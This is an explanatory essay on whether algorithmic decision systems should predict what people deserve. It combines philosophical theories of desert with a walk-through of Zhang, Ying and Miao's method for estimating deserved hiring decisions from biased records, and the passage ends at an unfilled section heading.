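# Should AI decision systems aim at what people deserve?

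## Deserving something and being given it

In moral philosophy, desert is what a person deserves because of something about them. A student might deserve a high grade for excellent coursework, for instance, or a criminal a harsh penalty for a vicious crime. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have used the idea in theories of justice, and they still disagree about how much weight to give it. It now also matters in practice to people who build the statistical models that help employers, banks, universities and courts decide whom to interview, lend to, admit or detain. These builders have to choose what a model will predict, and they usually choose something in the records, such as whom a firm called back or which borrowers repaid. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), three statisticians at Peking University, propose that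 the model instead predict the decision each person deserved, which no record contains.

### The form of a desert claim

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the standard formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the deserver, M is the thing or treatment deserved, and B is the desert base, the feature of S that makes S deserve M. For example, a student (S) deserves a high grade (M) in virtue of having written a good paper (B). Many claims also name a distributor, the person or institution that should provide the treatment. An elderly professor, for instance, deserves respect from his unruly students in particular. Other claims name no distributor. Someone who has had a run of misfortunes may deserve some good luck, though no person or institution is responsible for providing it.

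The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) set the terms for much of the later debate, collected examples of desert that few people would dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* lists several: an athlete may deserve a prize for excelling in a competition, a criminal may deserve the contempt of his community, and the victim of an industrial accident may deserve compensation from a negligent employer. These people are deserving for very different reasons, since one performed well, one did wrong and one got hurt. Feinberg thought it impossible to state general conditions for desert because what makes someone deserving varies with the kind of treatment. According to Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, Feinberg did sort the treatments into kinds. With punishments, rewards and compensation, a person can deserve good or deserve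 ill. With prizes and grades, a person either deserves them or does not. A job interview looks more like a prize, because an applicant who does not deserve one does not therefore deserve anything bad.

Napoletano (2021) disputes even the example of grades, arguing in *Measurement and Desert* that students cannot deserve them because a grade is a measurement. The Blog of the APA's *Measurement and Desert* (2022) attributes the impression that grades are deserved to the harm a bad grade can do, which makes it feel like a punishment. If the argument is right, an applicant's test score presumably can be accurate or inaccurate but not deserved, though she could still deserve the job that depends on it.

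Feinberg required the base for desert, meaning what makes a person deserve something, to be a fact about that person, "some possessed characteristic or prior activity", so nobody can deserve prison for someone else's crimes. This is perhaps the least controversial principle in the field, but it still allows some implausible bases. If punishing an innocent man would have good consequences, then it is a fact about him that punishing him would do good. The principle allows that fact as a base, though hardly anyone would say that he deserves the punishment. Some philosophers have therefore added that people must be responsible for the base and must already have it when they begin to deserve something. Both additions are contested.

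People can also agree that someone deserves something and disagree about why. The Stanford entry describes an employee who works hard, is productive, is loyal to the firm and needs more money because of health problems in the family. Everyone may accept that this employee deserves a raise, whether they think the reason is effort, output, loyalty or need. But a general rule also has to cover a colleague who works just as hard and produces half as much, and whether that colleague deserves a raise depends largely on which of these reasons the rule counts.

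### Entitlement

People are entitled to what the rules of an existing institution grant them. A customer with a written guarantee is entitled to a refund on faulty goods because the guarantee provides for one. People can deserve something without any such rule, and what they deserve often differs from what they are entitled to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) distinguishes deserving something from being entitled to it with the example of a race in which all blonde runners get a ten-second head start. A blonde runner narrowly beats a brunette. The rules entitle the blonde to the medal, but the brunette deserves it because she was the fastest. A desertist, someone who holds that justice consists wholly or mainly in people getting what they deserve, concludes that this is a bad race and that the organisers ought to change its rules so that the runner who deserves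 the medal is also entitled to it. A libertarian finds nothing to correct, provided that the runners freely chose to take part and nobody misled them about the rules.

What people deserve can differ from what they are given even when the rules look reasonable. Suppose a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild who never treated him with respect, and nothing to a poor one who cared for him. The law clearly gives the heir the money, but many people would deny that the heir deserves it. Or suppose an athlete trains for years, at some sacrifice, and the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute. No rule promises a contest to those who train hard, yet she seems to have deserved the chance to compete. Checking whether everybody followed the rules would find nothing wrong in either case.

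None of this shows that desert should override entitlement. Feinberg held that a person's deserving something is always a reason to give it to them, though not always a conclusive one, and in his examples entitlement usually prevails. If the fastest runner in a fair race loses because of an injury halfway round, the trophy still goes to whoever crosses the line first. So a person can accept the distinction between desert and entitlement and still think that the organisers must hand over the prize they promised.

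Hiring rules can also give some applicants a head start. If a firm interviews everyone a current employee recommends, its policy entitles a recommended applicant to an interview. The firm's files will record that she got one, but a statistician who later reads them cannot tell from that entry alone whether she deserved it.

### How a decision system learns

Entries of this kind are the raw material of a decision system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, set out the basic machinery. For each person there are features, the things the decision-maker can observe, such as income and credit history. There is also a target, written Y, which the decision-maker does not yet know and wants to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay a loan. A training example pairs one past person's features with a label,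 the recorded value of the target for that person. From many such pairs a learning algorithm estimates a score

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of a positive result among people whose features X take the values x. The system then says yes to everyone whose score passes a threshold.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Suppose instead that a wasted interview is three times as bad for a firm as a missed good candidate. The expected loss is then 3(1 − p) for interviewing someone with score p and p for passing them over, so the firm does better by interviewing only when p exceeds 3/4.

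A policy is a rule that maps information about people to what they receive, such as "Call everyone who scores above 3/4." People can write a policy by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from data. A reward function is the formula that scores a policy's results during training. In the interview example, it could subtract a penalty for each mistake. Classification assumes that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome being predicted. Barocas and colleagues point out that this is often false. For example, a forecast that a student may drop out can prompt help that keeps her enrolled. A reward function can take this effect into account by giving credit when she stays.

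None of this determines what Y should be. When a college selects applicants by hand, its staff argue about how much grades, character or hardship should count. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in the same textbook, explains that once the college trains a model to predict applicants' grade point average, the data determine the weights, and the argument shifts to what the model should predict. This target is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime, although many crimes never lead to an arrest.

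In the best-known failure of a proxy, an American health system wanted to pick out patients for extra care, and the developers of its algorithm had it predict healthcare costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because Black patients cost less than other patients who were equally ill. The usual lesson is that costs were a poor proxy for need. Barocas and colleagues add that the health system may really have wanted to cut costs, in which case the fault lay in its goal rather than the proxy. Making the algorithm's predictions more accurate would not reveal which explanation is right.

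### Three targets for one hiring system

Suppose a firm wants a model to choose which applicants to call for an interview. The easiest target is the observed decision, meaning whom recruiters called in the past, because every application file contains it. A model that predicts those decisions well will copy the recruiters, including their prejudices. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were random, a difference in qualifications is a poor explanation of the gap.

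The firm could instead choose the observed outcome, which is who performed well once hired. Someone would have to turn "performed well" into a number, so this choice is less objective than it sounds. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which an employer picks out current staff whom it considers good, has them play cognitive-test games, and trains a model to find applicants with similar traits. The labels are managers' opinions, so the system comes close to copying past decisions again. Gala and colleagues show how much the definition matters with a simulator, built on real test data, in which users decide how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint each count towards being a "good" employee. Different definitions, even from the same user, often lead to very different proportions of men and women among those selected.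 Sales figures or length of service would be more objective measures, but they exist only for people whom the firm hired.

The remaining option is desert, meaning who deserved the call. Zhang and colleagues name this the desert decision and tie it to a person's actions, efforts or abilities.

An invented applicant shows how the three can differ. Nadia studied in the evenings for four years to earn a bookkeeping qualification and came top of her class. A shipping company rejects her application because of her surname. A furniture wholesaler calls her, hires her and seats her among colleagues who dislike people of her background and withhold the files she needs. Her work suffers, and she leaves within the year.

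| | Called back? | Performed well? | Deserved the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping company | No | No record | Yes |
| Furniture wholesaler | Yes | No | Yes |

If the shipping company trains a model on its callbacks, this file counts against the next applicant like Nadia. The wholesaler's file also counts against her if that company trains a model on performance, even though its recruiters did nothing wrong. The entries in the last column aren't in any personnel file. They come from the story, on the assumption that skill and preparation make someone deserve an interview.

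Nadia's time at the wholesaler resembles a case in the Stanford entry on meritocracy. Daryl is more skilled, faster and more careful than John, but the other workers at the widget factory are racists who despise Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets per hour than John. A utilitarian may favour hiring John for that reason. The utilitarian can still agree that Daryl is better qualified. She and the desertist disagree about what hiring is for, so a more accurate forecast of widget production would not resolve their disagreement.

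An applicant's outcome can differ from what they deserve even when no colleagues are prejudiced. Applicants who plan to start a family are more likely to take leave or quit, and an employer may want people who will do neither. The textbook's chapter *Relative notions of fairness* uses this case to separate merit from desert. The chapter defines merit as whatever qualities advance the employer's goals, so an employer that values unbroken service could count family plans against an applicant. Desert, in the chapter's account, depends on how well people have done on the dimensions they could expect an employer to judge, and those who have built up the same skills deserve the same assessment. Writers disagree about how merit and desert are related. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan, for example, treats merit as an important basis of desert.

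Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that helps to hire, lend, grade or punish should aim at the decision people deserve, because the observed decision is a potentially biased proxy for it. A second view is that the model should forecast outcomes as accurately as it can, and that people should settle questions of justice separately, when they decide what to do with the forecast. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) supplies a premise for this view, that a prediction can create unfairness only to the extent that it changes what happens. A third view is that what people deserve is the wrong standard for distributing jobs, loans and the like. Its most influential source is John Rawls. On Samuel Scheffler's reading of Rawls, people deserve whatever the principles of justice assign to them, so we cannot work out those principles by first asking what people deserve.

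## The case for predicting what people deserve

Desertists begin with what people deserve and judge institutions by whether people get it, which reverses the order that Scheffler finds in Rawls. John Stuart Mill thought this was the clearest form in which most people conceive of justice, though he did not hold the view himself. To derive a rule for training models from this view, desertists also need the statistical claim that the usual methods for making a model fair aim it at the wrong quantity.

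### How much of justice is desert

Desertism is too demanding if it covers everything people deserve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert points out, a perfectly just society would then be one in which every athlete won every competition she deserved to win and every neighbour received every apology he deserved. Political philosophers who defend desert hold a narrower view.

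Fred Feldman, whose book *Distributive Justice* (2016) supplied part of that entry, limits the theory to what citizens deserve from their country. It covers goods that a government provides, such as voting rights, police protection and tax refunds. It counts only desert bases that a government may properly consider, such as being a citizen or having suffered harm from a government agency. A country is just in this sense when its government ensures that citizens get what they deserve from it on these bases, even if they don't get what they deserve from other people, such as thanks from their children. One of the suggested bases is being vulnerable to robbers, which is closer to a need than to an achievement, so desert here is broader than the actions, efforts and abilities that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. The theory also applies more to a court or a tax office than to a private firm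 choosing whom to interview.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meritocracy, the Oxford political philosopher David Miller recognizes three principles of justice (desert, need and equality) and assigns each to a different kind of relationship. Desert applies where people deal with each other for practical ends, as they do at work. Miller thinks rewards at work should be proportional to contributions, and that hiring on merit generally comes closest to achieving this. If a firm hires the manager's nephew instead of a better candidate, the candidate can complain that the firm stopped her from earning what her contribution would have been worth.

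The public doesn't strictly separate desert from need. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* (2021) describes an experiment by Scott and Bornstein in which people imagined running a warehouse and had to divide money, food or medicine between two workers. Even when dividing medicine during a flood, 14.8% of participants considered only work performance, giving the more productive worker twice what he needed and the less productive worker half. Another 29.7% weighed performance alongside need. Miller suggests a milder role for desert in such cases. People could qualify for help by contributing something, or offering to, and after that only need would count. On his view, aiming at desert suits a hiring system much better than a system that rations medicine.

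In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) holds that justice is entirely a matter of people getting what they deserve. A just society gives people equal opportunity and then judges them strictly on their merits. The race in which blonde runners got a head start failed to judge people on their merits. In another race Mulligan describes, the officials keep time honestly, but the Black runners grew up malnourished while the White runners had elite trainers. The fastest runner gets the medal but has a weaker claim to deserve it.

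Mulligan traces the weakness to Feinberg's requirement that whatever makes a person deserving must be a fact about that person. Suppose Daisy beats Myrtle to a place at Yale because she is the better applicant, and she is better partly because her rich parents sent her to an elite school. To that extent, her merits are facts about her parents. Mulligan allows that Daisy may still deserve something, since opportunities are never perfectly equal and some people clearly deserve what they achieve. He concludes that governments should invest heavily in disadvantaged children and that employers should hire the best adult applicant. A hiring model can help only with the hiring. Even if it measured merit perfectly, it would overstate what applicants like Daisy deserve as long as childhood opportunities differ.

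Mulligan argues that employers must not discriminate on grounds irrelevant to merit. This leaves them a lot of discretion. He said on The Inequality Podcast that a university department could hire only professors who are good at winning grants, however badly they teach. This would be stupid, but it would still be hiring on merit. So two departments could weigh teaching and grants differently, pick different applicants as the most deserving, and both comply with the rule. Anyone who wants to train a model on the deserved decision would have to choose between the two departments' judgments.

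### Why desert should carry weight

These theories still lack an explanation of why one person's skill or hard work should oblige others to give her something. Appealing to good consequences or existing rules doesn't provide one, because either can support treatment that a person does not deserve, as in the examples of the innocent man and the blonde runner.

A more promising argument appeals to respect for people as agents, who choose what to do and shape their own lives. George Sher argues in his book *Desert* (1987) that an employer who hires on merit considers only how well the applicants could do the job, and so takes seriously what each of them could achieve by acting on purpose, including the ones who don't get the job. Mulligan adds that someone who aims for a job and prepares for it is changing who she is, and if the employer then decides based on her surname, she loses some control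 over her life.

This is a better explanation of why effort and training should count than of why inborn talent should, since nobody chooses their talents. Miller answers that desert rests on what people intentionally do, and that there is seldom any reason to ask what made those actions possible. On this view, Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds because he meant to run and win, however much he owed to his genes.

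Feinberg suggested a different ground, that some treatments are fitting responses to conduct. Reasonable people admire a rescue and resent a betrayal, and rewards and punishments are customary ways of expressing those attitudes. But a terrorist leader, and most of their community, may sincerely admire a follower who bombed a school, even though the bomber deserves no admiration. One could say instead that people deserve whatever attitudes it would be fitting to have towards them, but as the Stanford entry on desert notes, "fitting" then means almost the same as "deserved", so the explanation is circular. Mulligan seeks no further explanation, because he thinks it is no more useful to ask why a reward should fit its basis than to ask why it is unjust to punish someone for another person's crime.

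Sher and the philosopher Julian Lamont have suggested that desert has no single ground. On their view, someone who saves a life deserves a reward because giving it honours courage or the value of life, and a student deserves a high mark because giving it honours academic achievement. This fits the variety of Feinberg's examples. It also means that somebody has to say which value each decision should honour, and that the builders of a sentencing model could not simply reuse the idea of desert from a hiring model. Lamont has drawn the more damaging conclusion that desert has no moral content of its own and that its moral force comes entirely from the underlying values, though Mulligan disputes this. If Lamont is right, the builders of a model might do better to aim at those values directly.

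Mulligan puts most weight on intuition. He surveys research from child development to experimental economics and finds that people across cultures, classes and political parties want people to be rewarded on merit. This is good evidence that a meritocratic system would be popular. It is also evidence that such a system would be just, but only if widely shared intuitions are a guide to justice, as Mulligan thinks they are.

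### Who counts as similar

Computer scientists needed some theory of merit or desert well before 2026. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed what people now call individual fairness, which requires a system to treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. The proposal needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is small when they are alike in the ways that matter. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is

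|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where p(x) is person x's chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this requirement, because it gives one applicant a certain yes and another, who scored a hair less, a certain no. To avoid this, a system has to decide partly by chance near the threshold.

The requirement does not specify how to set the distances. An employer that wants cheap labour could count applicants as similar when they would accept similar pay, and then treat them with perfect consistency. Philosophers usually answer that people are similar when they have similar merit. But *Relative notions of fairness* defines merit by the employer's own goals, so the employer still decides who is similar. Applicants might instead think that two people have an equal claim to a job because they need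 it equally, or would benefit equally from it.

The chapter's notion of desert constrains employers more. Under it, a student who worked diligently for high grades has a stronger claim to a job than one who skipped the work and got middling grades, even if both would serve the employer equally well. Her claim is stronger because she had good grounds to believe her work would help her get such a job. What people have grounds to believe depends on what employers usually reward, so if employers stopped looking at grades, later students would presumably deserve less for earning high ones. Mulligan, by contrast, thinks that desert does not depend on such practices and should determine what employers reward.

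The chapter argues that broader ideas of equal opportunity also rely on merit. Some people want a college to judge applicants by how they would have performed with the same schooling as everyone else. Others want a society in which people of equal ability and ambition have equal prospects from the start. Both groups still compare people by merit, but by the merit they could have had, which application forms don't show.

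Deciding by what people deserve could in principle supply the missing distances between applicants. Two applicants would be close if they were about equally likely to deserve an interview. A firm would then satisfy individual fairness if each applicant's chance of getting an interview equaled their probability of deserving one.

### The wrong target

The argument that Zhang and colleagues make against the usual methods goes roughly as follows:

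1. A fair decision gives people what they deserve because of their actions, efforts or abilities.
2. Past decision-makers sometimes departed from this, partly because of a sensitive attribute such as race.
3. A model that predicts their decisions learns these departures along with everything else.
4. A fairness constraint restricts which rules the model may use, but among the permitted rules, training still picks the one that best matches the past decisions.
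5. A model can therefore meet the constraint and still select the wrong people.
6. So the model should predict the deserved decision, and treat the past decision as imperfect evidence of it.

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint and still deny people what they deserve. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply to a firm, and 40 in each group deserve an interview. Recruiters call all 40 deserving White applicants, only 20 of the deserving Black applicants, and nobody else. Equalised odds, a popular constraint, requires the model to select equal shares of the two groups among the applicants recruiters called, and equal shares among those they rejected. A model that copies the recruiters perfectly selects 100% of those they called and 0% of those they rejected in both groups, so it satisfies the constraint even though 20 Black applicants miss the interviews they deserve.

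Another constraint, statistical parity, requires the model to select Black and White applicants at equal rates. To meet it without dropping any White applicants, the firm has to select 20 more Black applicants. It can't tell from its records which 20 to choose, because the deserving applicants whom recruiters passed over are marked "no", just like the 60 who did not deserve a call. If recruiters turned Black applicants away mainly from sales jobs, the model will rate strong sales applicants low, and it may meet the constraint by giving many of the extra interviews to weak applicants for other posts.

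Mulligan makes a similar argument in his interview, without the statistics. He says that if evaluators unconsciously underrate Black applicants, merit requires adding points to those applicants' scores to correct the error. According to the wrong-target argument, the original scores were inaccurate, though many critics of such adjustments assume otherwise.

The argument works best against models that learn from people's decisions. A bank that trains its model on repayment is not copying its loan officers in the same way, because they didn't decide who would repay. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", which introduced equalised odds, illustrates it with loan defaults, where the recorded result is a much better standard than a prejudiced recruiter's callback. Someone who favours predicting outcomes can therefore accept everything said here about callbacks, and the case for predicting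 what people deserve rather than whether they will repay has to rest on the first premise, about what a fair decision is.

### Whether accuracy and fairness still conflict

A fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate, so firms and regulators have had to decide how much accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues argue that they can largely avoid this choice if they make desert the target. Write Y* for the deserved decision, S for race and V for the qualifications relevant to the job. Suppose that, among people with the same qualifications, race makes no difference to what they deserve. Then

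P(Y* = 1 | S, V) = P(Y* = 1 | V).

The left side is the best possible forecast of the deserved decision given an applicant's race and qualifications. The right side, which Zhang and colleagues call the desert decision rule, τ(V), ignores race. Since the two are equal, a firm loses no accuracy by ignoring race.

This is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the assumption that race has no bearing on the target. Given that assumption, a good forecast of the target doesn't need race. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions made by tossing a coin would also satisfy the assumption, so it can't be used to determine what people deserve. That requires a theory such as Miller's or Mulligan's.

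In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial applicants, so they knew both the decision each one deserved and the decision a biased decision-maker had recorded. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", which is 0.5 for pure guessing. With 2,000 applicants, the method designed to predict deserved decisions scored 0.803 on those decisions and 0.603 on the recorded ones. An ordinary model of the recorded decisions scored 0.604 on the deserved decisions and 0.768 on the recorded ones. Adding a fairness constraint to a model of this kind lowered its score on the recorded decisions to 0.622 but raised its score on the deserved ones to 0.724. In this simulation, at least, the accuracy that the model seemed to lose for the sake of fairness was mostly accuracy at reproducing bias.

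No method predicted both targets well, so the firm has to choose which one to predict accurately. Choosing desert may set back a firm's other goals considerably, as it did when the wholesaler hired Nadia, though a firm whose only goal is to give people the interviews they deserve loses nothing. The economist Steven Durlauf put a similar case to Mulligan, who answered that the firm should hire the best applicant anyway and that the loss is irrelevant to justice.

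*Relative notions of fairness* reaches a comparable result through the way it counts losses. When an employer switches to more relevant criteria, the chapter counts no loss to the employer, because better decisions serve its goals, "to the extent that those goals are morally legitimate". Most people would agree that a firm has no legitimate interest in pleasing racists, but it is harder to say that a small firm has no legitimate interest in avoiding paying for parental leave, or a lender in getting its money back. If desertists think such firms should bear the loss, they need to argue that this is just, since the mathematics shows only that the loss does not count as inaccuracy about desert.

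Some conflicts between accuracy and fairness remain even for a decision-maker who cares only about desert and equality. If one group went to worse schools, fewer of its members may have the qualifications in V, and a perfectly accurate desert decision rule would then select fewer of them. A university that also wanted equal admission rates would have to depart from the rule. Zhang and colleagues address this with an extension in which a disadvantaged group can deserve extra support, but the university has to decide how much support before it looks at the data.

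## How the desert decision is estimated from biased records

Since no file records who deserved an interview, Zhang and colleagues treat the recruiter's decision as a faulty measurement of the deserved one. Economists face a similar problem with surveys in which some people misreport whether they finished a degree. Someone who knows enough about how the errors arise can infer the true rates from the recorded answers, but not each person's true answer.

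### What the method has to find

As before, Y* is the deserved decision, S is race, and V is the relevant qualifications. Y is now the recruiters' decision. Y and Y* are 1 for a call and 0 for no call. S is 1 for White applicants, here the advantaged group, and 0 for Black applicants. V consists of Z and X. Z is an auxiliary variable, a yes-or-no clue to what the applicant deserves, such as whether a résumé is high or low quality. X is the remaining qualifications, such as experience and education.

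The unknowns are:

- τ0 and τ1, the probabilities of deserving a call for applicants with Z = 0 and Z = 1, which together make up the desert decision rule;
- α = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, S = 0), the discrimination rate, or the share of deserving Black applicants whom recruiters reject;
- β = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, S = 1), the preferential-treatment rate, or the share of undeserving White applicants whom recruiters call;
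- θ = P(Y ≠ Y*), the degree of unfairness, or the share of all applicants who got a decision they did not deserve.

All of these except θ can vary with X, so recruiters for one kind of job may discriminate more than recruiters for another.

### Three assumptions

For applicants with a given X, the records give only four numbers, the callback rate for each combination of race and Z. A full description of desert and bias needs twelve: the probability of deserving a call for each of those four combinations, and the probability of getting one for each of the eight combinations of race, Z and desert. Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions to supply the missing information.

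1. As before, race makes no difference to what equally qualified people deserve: Y* ⟂ S | V, where ⟂ means "is independent of". This leaves two probabilities of deserving a call instead of four.
2. Unfairness runs one way. Recruiters never call a Black applicant who doesn't deserve it, P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, S = 0, V) = 0, and never reject a White applicant who does, P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, S = 1, V) = 0. Also, α and β are below 1. This settles four of the eight probabilities of getting a call.
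3. Z is a clue to desert and has no bearing on the bias. Among applicants of the same race, X and desert, Z makes no difference to who gets a call: Z ⟂ Y | (S, X, Y*). But Z does help to predict Y* given S and X. The remaining four probabilities then reduce to α and β.

Zhang and colleagues support the assumption about race by quoting a 1996 ruling from an American appeals court. The court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

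One-way unfairness is a strict condition because it excludes ordinary mistakes as well as favouritism towards Black applicants. A recruiter violates it by losing a strong White applicant's résumé, or by calling a weak Black applicant after misreading a date.

The condition on Z can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose a professional certificate is a good sign that someone deserves an interview, but recruiters set their prejudice aside when they see one on a Black applicant's résumé. The certificate then changes α, so it can't serve as Z.

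### Solving for the deserved rates

Write μsz for the callback rate of applicants with S = s and Z = z. Under the assumptions, a Black applicant gets a call only by deserving one and escaping discrimination:

μ0z = τz(1 − α).

A White applicant gets a call either by deserving one or by not deserving one and getting preferential treatment:

μ1z = τz + (1 − τz)β = β + τz(1 − β).

With z equal to 0 or 1, that makes four equations in four unknowns. Dividing one equation for Black applicants by the other removes α, so μ01/μ00 = τ1/τ0. The rejection rate for White applicants is 1 − μ1z = (1 − β)(1 − τz), and the same trick removes β, so (1 − μ11)/(1 − μ10) = (1 − τ1)/(1 − τ0). Solving these two equations for τ0 and τ1 gives

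τz = μ0z(μ11 − μ10) / [μ01(1 − μ10) − μ00(1 − μ11)].

In a hypothetical example, recruiters reject 40% of deserving Black applicants (α = 0.4) and call back 20% of undeserving White applicants (β = 0.2).

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who deserve a call | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Black applicants called | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| White applicants called | 0.44 | 0.68 |

An analyst has only the last two rows. The callback rate for Black applicants doubles between the columns, so τ1 must be twice τ0. The rejection rate for White applicants falls from 0.56 to 0.32, so 1 − τ1 must be four-sevenths of 1 − τ0. Only τ0 = 0.3 and τ1 = 0.6 satisfy both conditions. The formula gives the same values. Its denominator is 0.36 × 0.56 − 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.144, so τ0 = 0.18 × 0.24 / 0.144 = 0.3 and τ1 = 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.144 = 0.6. The analyst can then calculate α as 1 − 0.18/0.3 = 0.4 and β as (0.44 − 0.3)/(1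 − 0.3) = 0.2.

If half the applicants are White, half have Z = 1, and race and Z are independent, then on average 45% of each race deserve a call. The degree of unfairness is

θ = 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.145.

These rates all describe groups of applicants. Of the Black applicants with Z = 1 whom recruiters rejected, 37.5% deserved a call, but we can't tell from the calculation which ones.

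Even without Z, the first two assumptions imply that the deserved rate lies between the callback rates for Black and White applicants, so between 0.18 and 0.44 in the first column. Economists call narrowing an answer to a range partial identification. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, obtained ranges using either a variable that affects the truth but not the misreporting, or one that affects the misreporting but not the truth. Zhang and colleagues in effect use both kinds, Z as the first and race as the second, and get a single value.

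The precision of that value depends heavily on Z. The denominator of the formula equals (1 − α)(1 − β)(τ1 − τ0). If Z is only weakly related to desert, the denominator is close to zero, and a small chance error in a callback rate becomes a large error in τ.

An analyst can check three consequences of the assumptions: employers call back White applicants at least as often as equally qualified Black applicants, Z affects each race's callback rate, and Z moves both rates in the same direction. If any of these is false, at least one assumption is false, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions could still be wrong even if all three hold.

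### Estimation with real data

The formula can give impossible values in a finite sample, such as a deserved rate above 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by modelling each of τ0, τ1, α and β as a curve in X that always lies between 0 and 1. They choose the four curves that together make the recorded decisions most probable, and allow more complicated curves as the sample grows. Statisticians call this sieve maximum likelihood.

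The estimation method needs a lot of data when X contains many qualifications. In theory, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−p/(2p+d)), where n is the number of applicants, d is the number of qualifications in X, and p measures how smooth the true curves are. If p is 2, halving the error takes 8 times as many applicants when X contains two qualifications and 128 times as many when it contains ten.

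Zhang and colleagues add a correction to their estimate of θ. The correction cancels most of the effect of errors in the curves, so they can calculate a confidence interval for θ.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

The records can't show how far the assumptions are from the truth, so the analyst has to try out different departures from them and see how much the results change. For one-way unfairness, the departures are δ0, the rate at which recruiters call undeserving Black applicants, and δ1, the rate at which they reject deserving White ones. If δ0 is 0.05 in the invented case, the same four callback rates imply deserved rates of about 0.24 and 0.56 instead of 0.3 and 0.6, and both pairs fit the records perfectly.

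For small departures, the error in the original formula is approximately

δ0(1 − τz)/(1 − α) − δ1τz/(1 − β).

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimate is robust, since small departures cause only small errors. But the first term grows with α, so the estimate is most sensitive to these departures where discrimination is worst.

Two more parameters, ζ0 and ζ1, describe how much the bias changes with Z. Suppose recruiters reject 40% of deserving Black applicants with ordinary résumés but 50% of those with good ones. The callback rate for Black applicants with good résumés falls to 0.30, and the original formula now gives deserved rates of 0.39 for ordinary résumés and 0.65 for good ones, although the true rates are still 0.3 and 0.6. An analyst who knew the right value of ζ0, which is 0.5/0.6 − 1 or about −0.17, could correct this exactly, but normally nobody knows that value.

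The parameter κ represents the assumption about race. It is the amount by which the deserved rate for White applicants exceeds the rate for equally qualified Black applicants. An analyst can vary κ to test the assumption, and an institution can use it to set the extra support for a disadvantaged group described earlier. If a firm decides that Black applicants' deserved rate should be ten percentage points higher, κ is −0.1, and the invented records imply deserved rates of 0.33 and 0.66 for Black applicants and 0.23 and 0.56 for White applicants. The degree of unfairness rises from 0.145 to 0.195 even though the recruiters' past decisions are the same, so it depends partly on the firm's moral views.

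### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times, with samples of 2,000 and 4,000 artificial applicants. They compared the desert method with four models of the recorded decision: an ordinary model, one that leaves out the sensitive attribute, one with a fairness constraint that removes the attribute's causal effect, and one that uses the reweighting method from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019). The scores below are for samples of 4,000 and use the same ranking measure as before, the area under the curve (AUC).

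| Method | Deserved decision | Recorded decision | Deserved decision, δ0 = δ1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert method | 0.820 | 0.606 | 0.803 |
| Ordinary model | 0.603 | 0.772 | 0.612 |
| Sensitive attribute left out | 0.766 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| Fairness constraint | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.721 |
| Jiang and Nachum | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.779 |

(The paper prints the wrong method's name above the 0.772, but its discussion makes clear that the figure belongs to the ordinary model.)

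Leaving out the sensitive attribute accounts for most of the desert method's advantage over the ordinary model, raising the score on deserved decisions from 0.603 to 0.766. Estimating the bias adds another 0.054, and Jiang and Nachum's simpler correction achieves more than half of that gain.

The estimate of θ is less robust than the ranking. When the assumptions held, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in 96.1% of runs with 4,000 applicants. This coverage fell to 91.4% when δ0 and δ1 were 0.05, and to 83.6% when they were 0.1. At 0.1, coverage was slightly higher in the smaller samples, at 85.1%. More data narrows the interval even when a wrong assumption has centered it on the wrong value.

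Zhang and colleagues generated these data to meet the method's assumptions. The sensitive attribute had no effect on desert, Z had no effect on the bias, and the analysis included every relevant qualification. The bias was also severe, with α and β each about 0.43 for an applicant in the middle of the range on both qualifications. So the simulations are good evidence that the estimator works when its assumptions hold and the bias is large, but they provide no evidence that the assumptions hold in any actual firm.

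### The résumé experiment

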